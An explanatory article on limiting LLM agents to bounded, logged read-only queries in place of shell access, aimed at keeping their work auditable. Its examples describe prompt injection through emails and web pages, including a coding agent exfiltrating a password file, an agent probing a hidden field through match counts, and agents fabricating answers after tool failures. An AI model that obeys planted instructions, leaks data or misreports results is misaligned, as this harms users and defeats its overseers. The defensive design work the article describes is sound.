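# Least-privilege evidence access for LLM agents: bounded queries instead of open shell access

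## What does it mean to give an agent least-privilege access to evidence?

Least-privilege evidence access means letting an AI agent investigate through a small set of read-only queries instead of a command line where it can run any program. The amount each query can return is capped, and every result is logged. The agent might be looking for the cause of a server failure, going through a set of accounts or checking what another agent did. The approach follows a computer security principle, about fifty years old, that a program should have only the access its task requires.

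### Agents, harnesses and tools

A language model on its own only produces text. An LLM agent is a language model running in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result as text, and repeats until it stops. The harness is the software that runs the loop, offers the tools and carries out the calls. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair ⟨M, H⟩ of model and harness, because the model alone does not determine what it can observe or which actions it may take. Limits on evidence access belong in the harness. A prompt asking the model to stay out of certain files is not such a limit. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) class such instructions as context that the model sees, and hold that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

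The model acts through tools. A typed tool is a named function with a fixed list of arguments and a defined kind of result. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's definition contains a name and a schema for its arguments, and may also describe the result. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes how a server advertises its tools, the model picks one and writes argument values that fit the schema, the server executes the call, and the result enters the model's context, the text it uses to work out its next step. With a hypothetical tool `read_log(service, start, end)`, the agent would choose only the values of the three arguments.

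A shell is a command line on which the agent can run any program its account permits. Harnesses usually present it as a tool that takes one text argument. That text can be a whole program, so the argument's type places almost no limit on what a call can do.

An evidence source is any store the agent may consult, such as logs, files, a database or the record of another agent's run. An investigation often needs more than one. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant agent whose user wanted February's spending tracked and a house-fund report brought up to date. The assistant replied only that it had updated the report. A second agent checking this work has to look at the saved data to confirm that the stored savings goal is $20,000, and at the 51-event record of the run to confirm that the assistant consulted the right bank account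 before giving a total. It reaches both sources through bounded queries, which are read-only requests with fixed arguments and a cap on what they return.

### Two rules from 1975

The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), who write in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that fewer programs need auditing when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, which matters a good deal for investigating agents.

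Complete mediation is the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder apply it to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and they are wary of systems that save time by reusing the results of earlier checks. Complete mediation prevents anyone from bypassing the access limits set under least privilege.

Two smaller points in the same paper come close to the idea of a bounded query. The first is the advice to base access on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a list of allowed requests tends to cause a refusal, which somebody notices, while a mistake in a list of forbidden requests allows access, which may go unnoticed for years. This is a fair argument for giving an agent a few approved queries rather than a shell with some commands banned. The second is the protected subsystem, a set of programs that alone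 can access certain data and that outsiders can call only at specified entry points. An owner could use one to release the average of the values in a file while withholding the individual values.

These rules are hard to apply to agents. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) compare an agent with a phone app. The app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets its purpose from the user's instructions, so the permissions it needs can change from one message to the next. If a user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project's issue tracker, it needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks it to summarise the same issue, it needs only to read it.

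A different difficulty with complete mediation is deciding where to put the checkpoint. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that operate a web browser by clicks and keystrokes. A rule about clicks would be useless because a click's effect depends on the page. Whatever the agent clicks, the effect leaves the browser as a web request with a readable meaning, so ceLLMate enforces its rules on those requests. A shell raises the same problem because a checkpoint that inspects the command has only a line of text to check, while the program started by that line may open a thousand files.

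A system that checks every access can still allow the wrong request. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a system directory. A user told the compiler to write debugging output to the billing file in that directory, and it overwrote the billing records. The operating system checked the compiler's authority and allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

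*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure with an agent. A user asks the agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only restriction. The payment service then receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

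### Five levels at which to narrow

Least privilege for an agent is several decisions, and Surapani and colleagues separate them into five levels.

The first is the tool inventory, the set of tools the model can see. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats this set as the agent's standing authority, the power it holds whether or not it uses it, and proposes exposing high-risk tools only when the task calls for them. An extreme read-only case is the planning mode of LibreDB Studio, a database tool that *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) examines. The server gives the model no tools and reads the database itself before the model's first turn, using statements it composes, so the model gets evidence but never chooses what to read. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol also allows a server to list only the tools that the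 caller's credentials cover.

The next level is the invocation, where the harness checks whether the current step needs the call. Suppose an agent investigating a crash is allowed to read both server logs and customer records, because a customer's request sometimes causes the crash. While the agent is still establishing when the failure began, it doesn't need customer records, so the harness can refuse a query for them. This is probably the hardest level to enforce, because the harness must have some information about what each step is for.

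At the argument level, least privilege limits what the agent may fill in. Baig and colleagues discuss a service that holds reservations for many hotels. The usual design takes a hotel identifier as an argument and checks that the account may see that hotel. They point out that the agent can then reach the records of every hotel the account covers, whatever the user asked about. If the account covers forty hotels, a misled agent can read all forty and pass the check every time. They propose deleting the argument. The tool becomes `get_reservations(status, date_from, limit)`, and the server takes the hotel from a signed credential, so the model cannot specify a different one. When the work does span several hotels, a separate tool lists the ones the account covers and the server checks the choice.

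The data level governs how much a query returns. In the checker that Sanayei and colleagues built, reading one event from a run returns at most the event's first 6,000 characters, and searching the run returns 20 matches unless the agent asks for a different number. Redaction also belongs at this level, since a log query can remove customers' addresses before the text reaches the model.

The last consideration is delegation, or which permissions a sub-agent inherits when another agent hands it part of the work. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a retrieval agent's summarising subtask, which should not inherit write access. Read access should be limited in the same way. A sub-agent that summarises one log file needs that file, but not everything else its parent can read. Some harnesses already support this. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each sub-agent has its own tool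 access and permissions.

An ordinary set-up can grant too much access in several ways at once. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that a user connects to the code-hosting site GitHub with an older, broad type of access token. A summary of the open issues in one repository requires only two read-only tools, confined to that repository. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, on every repository the user can reach. A narrower token would fix this only until the next task, repairing a failed build, which requires write access. The model also can't be relied on to choose a less privileged tool when a more powerful one is available. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test over 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of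 cases.

### Why reading needs limits of its own

An agent may need limits on what it reads as well as on what it does. The browser agent that Gertler and colleagues use as their example is restricted mainly in what it does. It searches and reads without asking, within a set of permitted sites, but needs the user's approval to sign in, upload a file or submit a form. That is sensible for many purposes. But Saltzer and Schroeder listed the unauthorised release of information as a violation separate from its modification, and agents raise other concerns besides release.

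What an agent reads affects what it does next. Baig and colleagues describe the arguments of an agent's next call as samples from a distribution conditioned on everything in the context. Reading an irrelevant file usually doesn't harm a conventional program, but it may change an agent's whole line of inquiry.

Read access can also lead to leaks. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read a secret and send it away on a stranger's instructions. The risk therefore depends on the whole session, and a tool that searches email can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing which other tools the agent has. Revoking access later does not undo the exposure, because the text stays in the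 context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose treating a session that has held sensitive data as sensitive until someone discards its context. Permitted reads can also reveal more together than they do separately. Surapani and colleagues point out that an assistant with access to a calendar, locations, email and contacts may infer relationships that no single source discloses, and a cap on each query does little to prevent that.

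Another risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a document, web page or log entry, hoping the model will obey them. A harness can't simply forbid agents to act on what they read, because much of their usefulness depends on doing so. For example, an agent summarising issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and reasonably read that one too. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that attackers exploit the same mechanism. Legitimate and hostile instructions differ in where they came from and how far they shift the task.

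A read-only label addresses none of this, and may not guarantee that the tool only reads. In MCP, the label is a hint from whoever runs the server, and the Model Context Protocol blog warns that an untrustworthy server can label a tool read-only and still delete files.

### From ranked search to an open shell

The interfaces through which an agent can get evidence form a range, which runs roughly as follows from least freedom to most.

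With ranked search, the agent submits a query and a search engine returns the few passages it scores highest. The agent does not choose which file to open or where a passage begins.

With typed reads, the agent requests a specific item, such as one event by its number, the value stored at a given path, or the first rows of a spreadsheet. The catalogue in Sanayei and colleagues includes a query that takes two events and returns which came first. The agent can follow a lead from one item to the next, but only if someone anticipated that step and wrote a function for it.

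File reading plus pattern search removes that restriction. The agent can open any file within the permitted directories and search the contents for any pattern of characters, but it has to count and compare by reading. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an auditor for automated research that has file reading, content search and file-name matching, but no tool for writing, editing or fetching web pages. The auditor also has shell commands, which give it broader access. Because a shell command can write a file, leaving out the write tool guarantees little. Providing the evidence on a read-only file system protects it, because a write then fails whichever command attempts it.

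A restricted program is code that the agent writes and that can act only by calling typed tools from an approved list. The program can loop over five hundred log entries and return a single count, but every access still goes through a tool that can deny it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe two such designs, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program that would solve the task. Ordinary security analysis can then trace how data would flow through the program. The approach assumes that the tools have clear meanings, because a program made of mouse clicks would be no easier to analyze than the clicks themselves.

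An open shell in isolation lets the agent run any command, but only inside a separate machine or sandbox whose outside connections someone else controls. The investigator might get a copy of the logs and no network access. Gertler and colleagues stress that isolation and permission fail separately. A process can destroy files it should not have touched without leaving an intact sandbox.

An open shell on a live system gives an agent the broadest access. The agent is limited only by what its account permits, which may include altering the logs under investigation.

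This order reflects how freely the agent can phrase a request, not how much data it can reach. A ranked search over a company's entire mail archive exposes far more private material than an open shell in a sandbox that holds one log file. Someone choosing an interface has to decide both what the agent may ask and what data it can reach.

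## How is a bounded query interface built?

A bounded query interface is a layer of code between the agent and the evidence sources. When the agent sends a request, the code checks it, runs it, trims the result to a size limit, writes a log entry and returns the text. One unusually well-documented example is the interface in SAURON, a checker that Sanayei and colleagues built to judge another agent's work against a list of criteria.

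### A fixed catalogue

SAURON's catalogue contains 16 read operations, and the agent can't add more. Seven work on the record of the run, four on the data the run left behind, and five on files. For example, `trace_search` takes a pattern and returns the matching events with some text around each match. `artifact_inspect_formula` takes a file, a sheet and a cell, and returns the cell's content and whether it is a formula or a typed-in value.

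SAURON's agent uses broad queries to locate evidence and targeted queries to fetch it. To check the $20,000 house-fund goal, it searches the stored data for the right entry and then reads the single value there. To check whether a saved Amazon total is correct, it finds and reads two figures, $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data the assistant had retrieved. They differ, so the criterion fails. This saves a lot of reading because broad queries return short summaries and the agent opens only the few items it needs.

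The right tools for a catalogue depend on the evidence available. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) lists fixed tool sets for diagnosing several kinds of system. The eight tools for the bank system include one for access logs and one for slow steps in handling a request. None of the telecom system's seven tools reads logs, because that system provides no log data.

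Besides its query catalogue, SAURON has a tool called `run_python`, which lets the agent run its own code in a scratch copy of the files. The tool returns the output with an execution number that the agent can cite later. Sanayei and colleagues instruct the agent to use it for jobs such as scanning every sheet of a workbook for error cells, which would be tedious with a 15-row preview. The code can read far more than any single query returns, but the cap on response size still applies to what it prints. An optional extension also lets the agent call read-only tools on outside servers.

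Many existing tools do not declare the form of their output. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers, of which only 234 did. Anyone who builds a query interface on such a server has to supply the missing definitions. Without them, the code cannot reliably distinguish a customer's address from an error message in a result.

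### Arguments and locators

Before running a query, the interface checks that the query's arguments have the right form. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that study electric power grids, puts an adapter between the agent and the tools. The adapter checks each command against the tool's schema and the agent's remaining budget. It can fix unambiguous errors, such as a number sent as text, and it records each fix. It also records commands it can't execute, so a reviewer can see what the agent attempted as well as what it obtained.

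An agent can pass a query a well-formed argument that is still wrong. If a shop's database stores the category "women" and the agent filters for "women's wear", the query runs without error but finds nothing. *BridgeScope* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a database toolkit from Alibaba, has a lookup tool that returns the stored values closest in meaning to a keyword, so the agent can use a value that exists.

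Code can also catch some of these mistakes before the query runs. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system for data-analysis agents that records what it has observed about each table and checks later operations against those records. In one example, an agent tries to place two top-five rankings side by side but gives no rule for pairing the rows. The query would combine every row of one ranking with every row of the other and return a normal-looking table of 25 rows. RADAR rejects the query and prompts the agent for a pairing rule.

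A locator is an exact pointer to a piece of evidence. In SAURON, every event in the run has an identifier, every file has a path, and every stored value has a path such as `budget.house_fund.goal`. A locator for a spreadsheet cell needs both a sheet name and a cell address. The agent gets locators from broad queries and uses them in targeted queries to retrieve the full items. It must also attach a locator to each claim it makes, so that separate code can fetch the source and check the claim.

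RADAR records coverage along with its locators, noting whether it inspected each source in full or stopped at a limit. This matters when a search returns nothing, because the evidence could be in a part of the source that RADAR didn't inspect.

### Caps and budgets

Without caps, one careless query can fill the model's context. Weng and colleagues estimate that passing a housing table of 20,000 rows and ten columns through a model once uses about 750,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. SAURON sets a limit for each kind of content.

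| What the agent requests | Default limit |
|---|---|
| Search of the run or the stored data | 20 matches |
| One event | First 6,000 characters |
| One page of a long event | 20,000 characters |
| Events around a chosen event | 3 before and 3 after, each summarised in 400 characters |
| One structured value | 6,000 characters |
| Text of a file | 8,000 characters |
| Spreadsheet preview | 15 rows and 12 columns |
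| List of files | 300 files |
| Any complete response | 24,000 characters |

Some of these values are only defaults. The agent can ask for more than 8,000 characters of a file, for instance, but the whole response, including formatting, must still fit within 24,000. The code should enforce such a limit on both the request and the result. Millstone and colleagues enforce their record limit again after the data arrives, in case the source did not apply it.

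A session budget limits how much an agent can retrieve in total. Caps on single results don't, because an agent can page through a long event 20,000 characters at a time and then open the next one. With *n* criteria to judge, SAURON by default allows 20 + 10*n* searches of the run, 30 + 15*n* reads from it, and another 30 + 15*n* queries on stored data and files. A session with three criteria therefore gets 50 searches, 75 reads and 75 queries on data and files. It also gets 42 turns, 700,000 tokens and 25 minutes.

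If the agent uses up its searches, it can still read events it has already located. If it runs out of turns, tokens or time, it gets one last turn to decide from the evidence it has already verified, without any new queries. SAURON marks anything still undecided as lacking evidence. The adapter in *PowerAgentBench-SS* shows the agent its remaining budget at every turn, so it can save a few queries for the end.

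Budgets also protect the evidence source. Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe Diviner, an agent system that Meta uses to find the causes of infrastructure failures. They warn that agents can overload monitoring services designed for people, who send queries much more slowly. Diviner's code therefore limits retries and concurrent sub-agents, and sets a deadline for every call.

### Messages for refusal and truncation

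A shortened result can look like a complete one. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a service that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". No error occurs, and the user has no reason to doubt the answer.

The interface should mark any result it cuts short. When a SAURON response would exceed 24,000 characters, the code returns only the beginning and end of the text, with the original length and a truncation marker. A page from a long event comes with its position and a note of whether more remains. *PrologMCP* (2026), a tool interface for the logic programming language Prolog, similarly marks searches that exceed the depth limit. It returns the solutions it found with the field `depth_exceeded: true`, and the agent can retry with a higher limit.

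In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) measured how an explicit error message affects a model's honesty. They wrote 1,024 questions that could be answered only by using a tool, and made the tool return an unusable result every time. They counted a response as dishonest if the model asserted a value that the result couldn't support, or declined to answer for an invented reason. When the tool reported an error, 0.0% of responses were dishonest. When it reported success but replaced the value with a redaction mark, 45.3% were. The rate was 23.3% for corrupted values and 8.1% for empty results.

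The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models, though three other models showed the same pattern. The figure for truncated results was only 3.5%, but it probably doesn't apply to a list that stops after 20 matches. Truncation in this test removed the value the question asked for, which left an obvious gap, and a shortened list has no such gap.

Refusals also need careful wording. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that how a search tool phrases a refusal determines whether an agent declines to answer. At a minimum, the agent must be able to tell "you may not read this" from "this does not exist".

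Designs differ in how much more they disclose. BridgeScope labels each table in the database description with the user's permissions, so an agent can see in advance which tables it can't access. When the user lacked the necessary permissions, these labels and the toolkit's separate tools cut token use by 30% to 82% compared with a general SQL tool, because the agent gave up sooner. Millstone and colleagues return only a failure, without naming the rule or giving the reason. They point out that a warning can reveal that protected data exists, but also that an agent may mistake a silently filtered view for a complete one.

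A count of matching rows can reveal what a hidden field contains. In one trial, an agent could filter on an email field that it couldn't see. It tried one fragment after another and reported the number of matching rows, which was two for "@partner" and one each for "yara" and "singh". An interface that always reports the total number of matches would help this agent as much as an honest investigator. The total is still worth reporting in most investigations, because an agent can't judge its own conclusion without knowing how much it has missed. The exception is when the mere existence of the data is sensitive.

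### When finding nothing counts as evidence

Investigators often need to establish that something did not happen. Caps on query results make this harder, because a query that returns at most 20 matches can't show the agent all the evidence it needs.

SAURON's queries can search the whole record of a run and still return a short answer. To establish that the assistant never called a certain tool, the agent submits the tool's name, and the code checks every recorded tool call in the run. An ordinary search with no matches doesn't establish this, and neither does a truncated view. Even the complete check can't prove a broader claim, such as that the assistant never misused its memory, because it might have done so by other means.

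RADAR applies a similar rule to table columns. Suppose an agent filters for the country "United States", but RADAR's list of values for that column contains only "USA" and "Canada". If the list comes from a partial preview, RADAR lets the query run because other values may exist. It rejects the query only if the list is complete, meaning that the list has no duplicates, its length equals the number of distinct values in the column, and that number is within a set bound.

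Failed queries need a rule of their own. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a timeout, a denial or a partial response is not evidence that a symptom is absent. Diviner therefore sorts results by what they can support:

- Returned data can count as evidence once the code has checked its scope and origin.
- A valid empty result can count against a hypothesis, but only for the system and time range that the query covered.
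- An invalid or denied request supports nothing, and the agent has to correct it or report the denial.
- A timeout or a fault in the source supports nothing either, though the failure stays in the record.

Without this safeguard, an agent that suspects a memory fault might rule it out just because its query of the memory logs timed out.

Query design also can't make up for missing records. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, notes that records of individual requests are often only a sample, and that some components produce none. An event may therefore have happened even if a complete search of the store finds no record of it.

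### A log entry for every call

The interface logs every call, including failed calls. Diviner's records contain the observation or a pointer to it, the system and time range queried, the service that returned it, the sub-agent that made the query, the step of the plan it was working on, and the outcome. They also include the tool's version, since the same query can mean something different after an update.

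The code must write these entries, because an agent's account of what it read may be wrong. Diviner keeps evidence separate from the model's text, and nothing the model writes can enter the evidence store as an observation.

It is less clear how much of each result the log should keep. Storing the full text lets a reviewer see exactly what the agent saw, even after the source has changed, but it also creates a second copy of any sensitive text. Millstone and colleagues recommend audit records that are minimal, short-lived and separate for each customer. A possible compromise is to store a pointer to the source and a fingerprint of the text, but this works only while the source still exists.

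### Why the checks run outside the agent

If these rules were only in the prompt, the model would have to enforce them on itself while reading text that may be written to make it break them.

Millstone and colleagues tested whether agents handle data more safely when code restricts their tool calls than when they only have rules in a prompt. The agents worked with simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track tasks and support requests. Both groups of agents had the same prompt with six data-handling rules. For one group, code between the agent and the tools could also deny a call, narrow it or remove fields from the result. The researchers counted a failure when protected data reached the model, a protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. The failure rate was 57.6% with the prompt alone and 0.2% with the added code.

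The results also suggest that prompt rules reduce what agents disclose but have little effect on what they read. Agents with the six rules disclosed protected values in their answers at a rate of 3.7%, compared with 27.5% for agents with no rules. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials with the rules, compared with 55.1% without them.

The added code reduced the share of tasks that agents fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. This drop overstates the loss for ordinary users, because the researchers chose tasks in which the rules should usually intervene, and 10 of the 71 asked for something the code was supposed to deny. On the five tasks that needed no intervention, agents with the code fulfilled 90.0%, but five tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

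The checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. In a test of their hotel-reservation design, Baig and colleagues gave database credentials only to the tool server, so the agent's tools were supposed to be its only route to the data. But they had also given a shell to three of the five model families they tested, which turned out to be an unplanned variable. The agent must also be unable to set its own identity. In the design of Millstone and colleagues, the platform attaches the identity to each call outside the arguments, because an agent that could fill in its own name could choose whose limits applied.

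Prompts can still improve how a model interprets results, though they are a poor way to control which results it receives. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered, dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%.

### Typed tools that accept free code

SAURON mostly fixes the form of each question in advance. RADAR and BridgeScope also give the agent typed tools, but leave it much more freedom in what it writes.

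RADAR has eight typed operators. `Discover` finds sources, `Scan` loads a table, `UnionScan` joins several files into one, `Probe` inspects columns, `Query` runs a database query, `Answer` submits the result, and `Bash` and `Python` run shell commands and code. The agent has to declare the inputs and output of each `Query` or `Python` call, so RADAR can trace a result to the tables behind it. This makes the analysis easier to follow and check. The design is reasonable for catching mistakes in analysis, which is RADAR's purpose, but it does little to restrict the agent, which still has a shell.

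Database servers commonly offer one general tool, `execute_sql`, that accepts any SQL statement, so an agent with that tool can read a table or delete it. In BridgeScope, Weng and colleagues replace it with a separate tool for each action, including `select`, `insert` and `update`. An agent gets a tool only if its user may perform that action on at least one table. When the agent calls the tool, the code also checks every table the statement touches.

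The division didn't appear to make the agents less capable. On 300 database tasks, half reading and half writing, their accuracy was comparable to that of agents with the general tool. An agent working for a read-only user receives only `select`, so its tool list makes clear from the start that it can't change the data. But `select` still accepts any read query, so it could return every row of every permitted table. BridgeScope restricts which operations the agent can perform, and a builder who also wants to limit how much it reads would have to add caps.

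### A worked example

Suppose card payments start failing at 14:00, and an agent has to decide whether to restart the payments server. A restart would help if the server is stuck, but not if the fault lies with the card network. It would also cut off any payment in progress.

The agent has a small catalogue of read operations, which doesn't include the restart. The survey of network agents also separates query tools, which expose evidence, from change tools, which alter the system. Here the restart is a change tool with its own approval step. The agent makes three queries.

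| Query | Result returned to the agent |
|---|---|
| `search_log(service=payments, pattern="timeout", start=14:00, end=14:20)` | **Truncated.** Matches 1 to 20 of 312, covering 14:00:07 to 14:01:12. Every line reads "timeout waiting for card network". To see more, narrow the time range or request the next page. |
| `read_log(service=payments, start=14:18:00, end=14:18:30)` | **Complete.** 41 lines, of which 8 read "timeout waiting for database connection, 50 of 50 in use". |
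| `list_open_payments(service=payments)` | **Complete and empty.** No payments in progress at 14:21:40. |

The interface writes these log entries:

```
1  14:21:05  agent-7  search_log v3
   service=payments  pattern="timeout"  start=14:00  end=14:20
   outcome=truncated  returned=20 of 312  lines=48211-48299
   searches left=29

2  14:21:22  agent-7  read_log v3
   service=payments  start=14:18:00  end=14:18:30
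   outcome=complete  returned=41 of 41  lines=49690-49730
   reads left=44

3  14:21:40  agent-7  list_open_payments v1
   service=payments
   outcome=empty  returned=0 of 0  scope=all payments at 14:21:40
   reads left=43
```

The search result alone suggests a problem with the card network, which a restart would not fix. The agent can tell from the truncation message that the result covers little more than one minute out of twenty, so it reads half a minute from near the end of the period. At that point, the server is failing because all 50 of its database connections are in use.

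The list of open payments is empty, so nothing should be using those connections. The server has probably failed to release them after the earlier timeouts. A restart would free them without interrupting a customer. If that last query had timed out, the agent would have had no reason to believe that no payments were open, and the restart would have had to wait.

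## Why is a narrow interface easier to inspect than a shell?

A reviewer, human or model, checks an agent's conduct by reading its record. Suppose the record contains the call `read_log(service=payments, start=14:18:00, end=14:18:30)`. The reviewer can tell from this line that the call could have returned only 30 seconds of one service's log. A shell command is a program, so the reviewer has to work out what it does before knowing what it could have read.

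To trust the typed call, a reviewer must trust the code behind `read_log`, which may contain a mistake. But someone can check that code once and rely on it for every later call, as long as the log records the tool's version. An agent with a shell writes a new program almost every time, so the reviewer has to check new code for almost every call.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

A shell command can open files without naming them, taking their names from a variable, a pattern such as `*.log`, or another command's output. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists constructions that "run more than they show", including inline code in another language and text passed to a second shell. Even checking a project's status with a version-control tool can run a program named in the project's configuration. The output doesn't reliably show which files the command read either, because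 it may be a single number.

No general method can determine from a program's text alone what the program will read. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will open the file `customers.csv`. Adding a last step that opens `customers.csv` to any calculation that touches no files would produce a program that opens the file exactly when the calculation finishes. The checker could then tell whether any such calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem, known as the halting problem. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises the result. *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024) informally paraphrases the theorem as the claim that all interesting questions about program behaviour are undecidable.

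Many individual shell commands are still easy to read. For example, `head -20 payments.log` is about as clear as a typed query. The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, so an approximate checker can still be useful if people accept some missed accesses or false alarms.

Shell commands are unusually hard to approximate, though. *An Order-Aware Dataflow Model for Parallel Unix Pipelines* (2020) points out that the number of Unix commands is unlimited, that each may behave arbitrarily, and that some exist only in binary form. The analyser Shseer, described in *Caruca* (2025), needs a complete specification of what each command does to the file system. Another analyser, ABash, finds real bugs in shell scripts, but *ShellFuzzer* (2024) notes that ABash guarantees neither completeness nor correctness because the shell language is so dynamic.

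A harness can avoid some of this difficulty by accepting only commands it can fully parse. Joshi proposes running a command without a person's approval only if the harness reads every character exactly as the shell would. His own harness doesn't yet meet this rule. A harness that met it would allow a short list of simple command forms and ask a person about everything else, which is close to a typed interface.

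### One question asked both ways

In the payments example, the agent needed to know what the server was waiting for at 14:18. These log entries show the typed query it made and a shell command that would answer the same question.

```
2  14:21:22  agent-7  read_log v3
   service=payments  start=14:18:00  end=14:18:30
   outcome=complete  returned=41 of 41  lines=49690-49730

2  14:21:22  agent-7  shell
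   command=grep -h "14:18:[0-2]" $(ls -t /var/log/payments/* | head -2)
           | grep timeout | cut -d' ' -f2- | sort | uniq -c
   exit=0
   output=8 timeout waiting for database connection, 50 of 50 in use
```

The shell command picks the two most recently changed files in a directory and selects the lines stamped 14:18:00 to 14:18:29. It then keeps the lines that mention a timeout, removes the timestamps and counts identical lines. This is a sensible way to get the answer and gives the agent much less text to read, but the reviewer learns less from it.

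| What the reviewer wants to know | Typed log | Shell log |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read from? | The payments log | The two newest files in a directory, without their names |
| What period did it cover? | 14:18:00 to 14:18:30 | The same half minute, on any day the two files cover |
| How much text reached the model? | 41 lines | One line |
| Was the result complete? | Yes, 41 of 41 lines | Unclear, because exit code 0 shows only that `uniq`, the last program, succeeded |
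| Where is the evidence? | Lines 49690 to 49730 | Unknown, and running the command again may select different files |

If one of the two files is yesterday's log, some of the eight database timeouts may be a day old, and the agent may be about to restart the server for a fault that no longer exists. The reviewer can't rule this out from the shell log.

The agent could have written a clearer command that named one file and a range of lines, but a shell doesn't require this. `read_log` won't run without a service and a time range.

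Missing fields can also make a rule impossible to check. Suppose the company forbids the agent to open the payments debug log, which contains card numbers and sits in the same directory. A reviewer checking this rule needs to know which files the agent opened, but the shell log has no field for that. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states the general result for a rule π that requires a set of fields F<sub>π</sub>. If one of those fields is missing from every relevant entry in a record L, then π(L) = ⊥, which means the rule is undecidable from that record, even if more entries of the same kind are added.

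Some harnesses have this gap by design. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) includes a shell tool description warning the model that the harness "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and recommending `git status` afterwards. That command lists changed files, so it doesn't show files the agent only read. The harness's typed `read_file` tool does record reads.

Neither log shows why the agent drew its conclusion. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. The typed log only makes it easier to find the evidence and judge whether it was good enough.

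### How agents use a shell in practice

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents don't mostly write simple commands like `head -20 payments.log`, which makes the argument more important. The study gave agents various tool interfaces on two sets of office tasks. TheAgentCompany has 174 tasks in a simulated software company, and APEX-Agents has 480 in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The figures below are for agents whose only tool was Bash, a common shell, and combine runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

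| Shell calls | TheAgentCompany | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Composed calls | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Calls with loops or conditions | 27.5% | 67.8% |
| Median commands per call | 4 | 1.5 |
| Median lines per call | 2 | 12 |

A call counts as composed if it has any one of several features, such as a pipe, a substitution or more than one line, so many composed calls are still easy to read. The figures also come from markers in the text, so they don't show which parts of a command ran.

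The low command count on APEX-Agents is misleading because it omits the code inside embedded programs. GPT-5.5's median call there contained one command, but 82.7% of its calls included a here-document, a block of text that can pass a whole script to a program such as Python. Opus 4.8 used here-documents in 16.8% of its calls. How hard a shell log is to review therefore depends partly on how the model writes its calls.

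A shorter log isn't necessarily clearer. In another version of the experiment, Mak and colleagues encouraged agents to save scripts and reuse them on later tasks, and the median call on APEX-Agents fell from 12 lines to 5. Agents used a saved script called `extract_text.py` in 254 of the 960 runs. Because an agent can rewrite this script between tasks, a reader who sees its name in the log can tell little about what it read unless the record also includes the script's contents at the time of the call.

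### Recording file access from the operating system

Programs normally open files through the operating system, which can record each access, so a reviewer doesn't have to infer file access from a command's text. This is probably the best answer to the inspectability argument. Two Linux systems show how it works for agents. Both use eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system.

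*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records an agent's exchanges with its model, along with the programs it starts and the files it opens. It matches the two records by tracing which program started which, looking for events shortly after a model's response, and comparing file names and commands in both. In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to read the system's password file and send it to an outside server, using a command that looked like a step in building the software. AgentSight captured the whole sequence, merged 521 events into 37, and passed them to a second model, which identified the attack. Monitoring slowed the agent by 2.9% on average.

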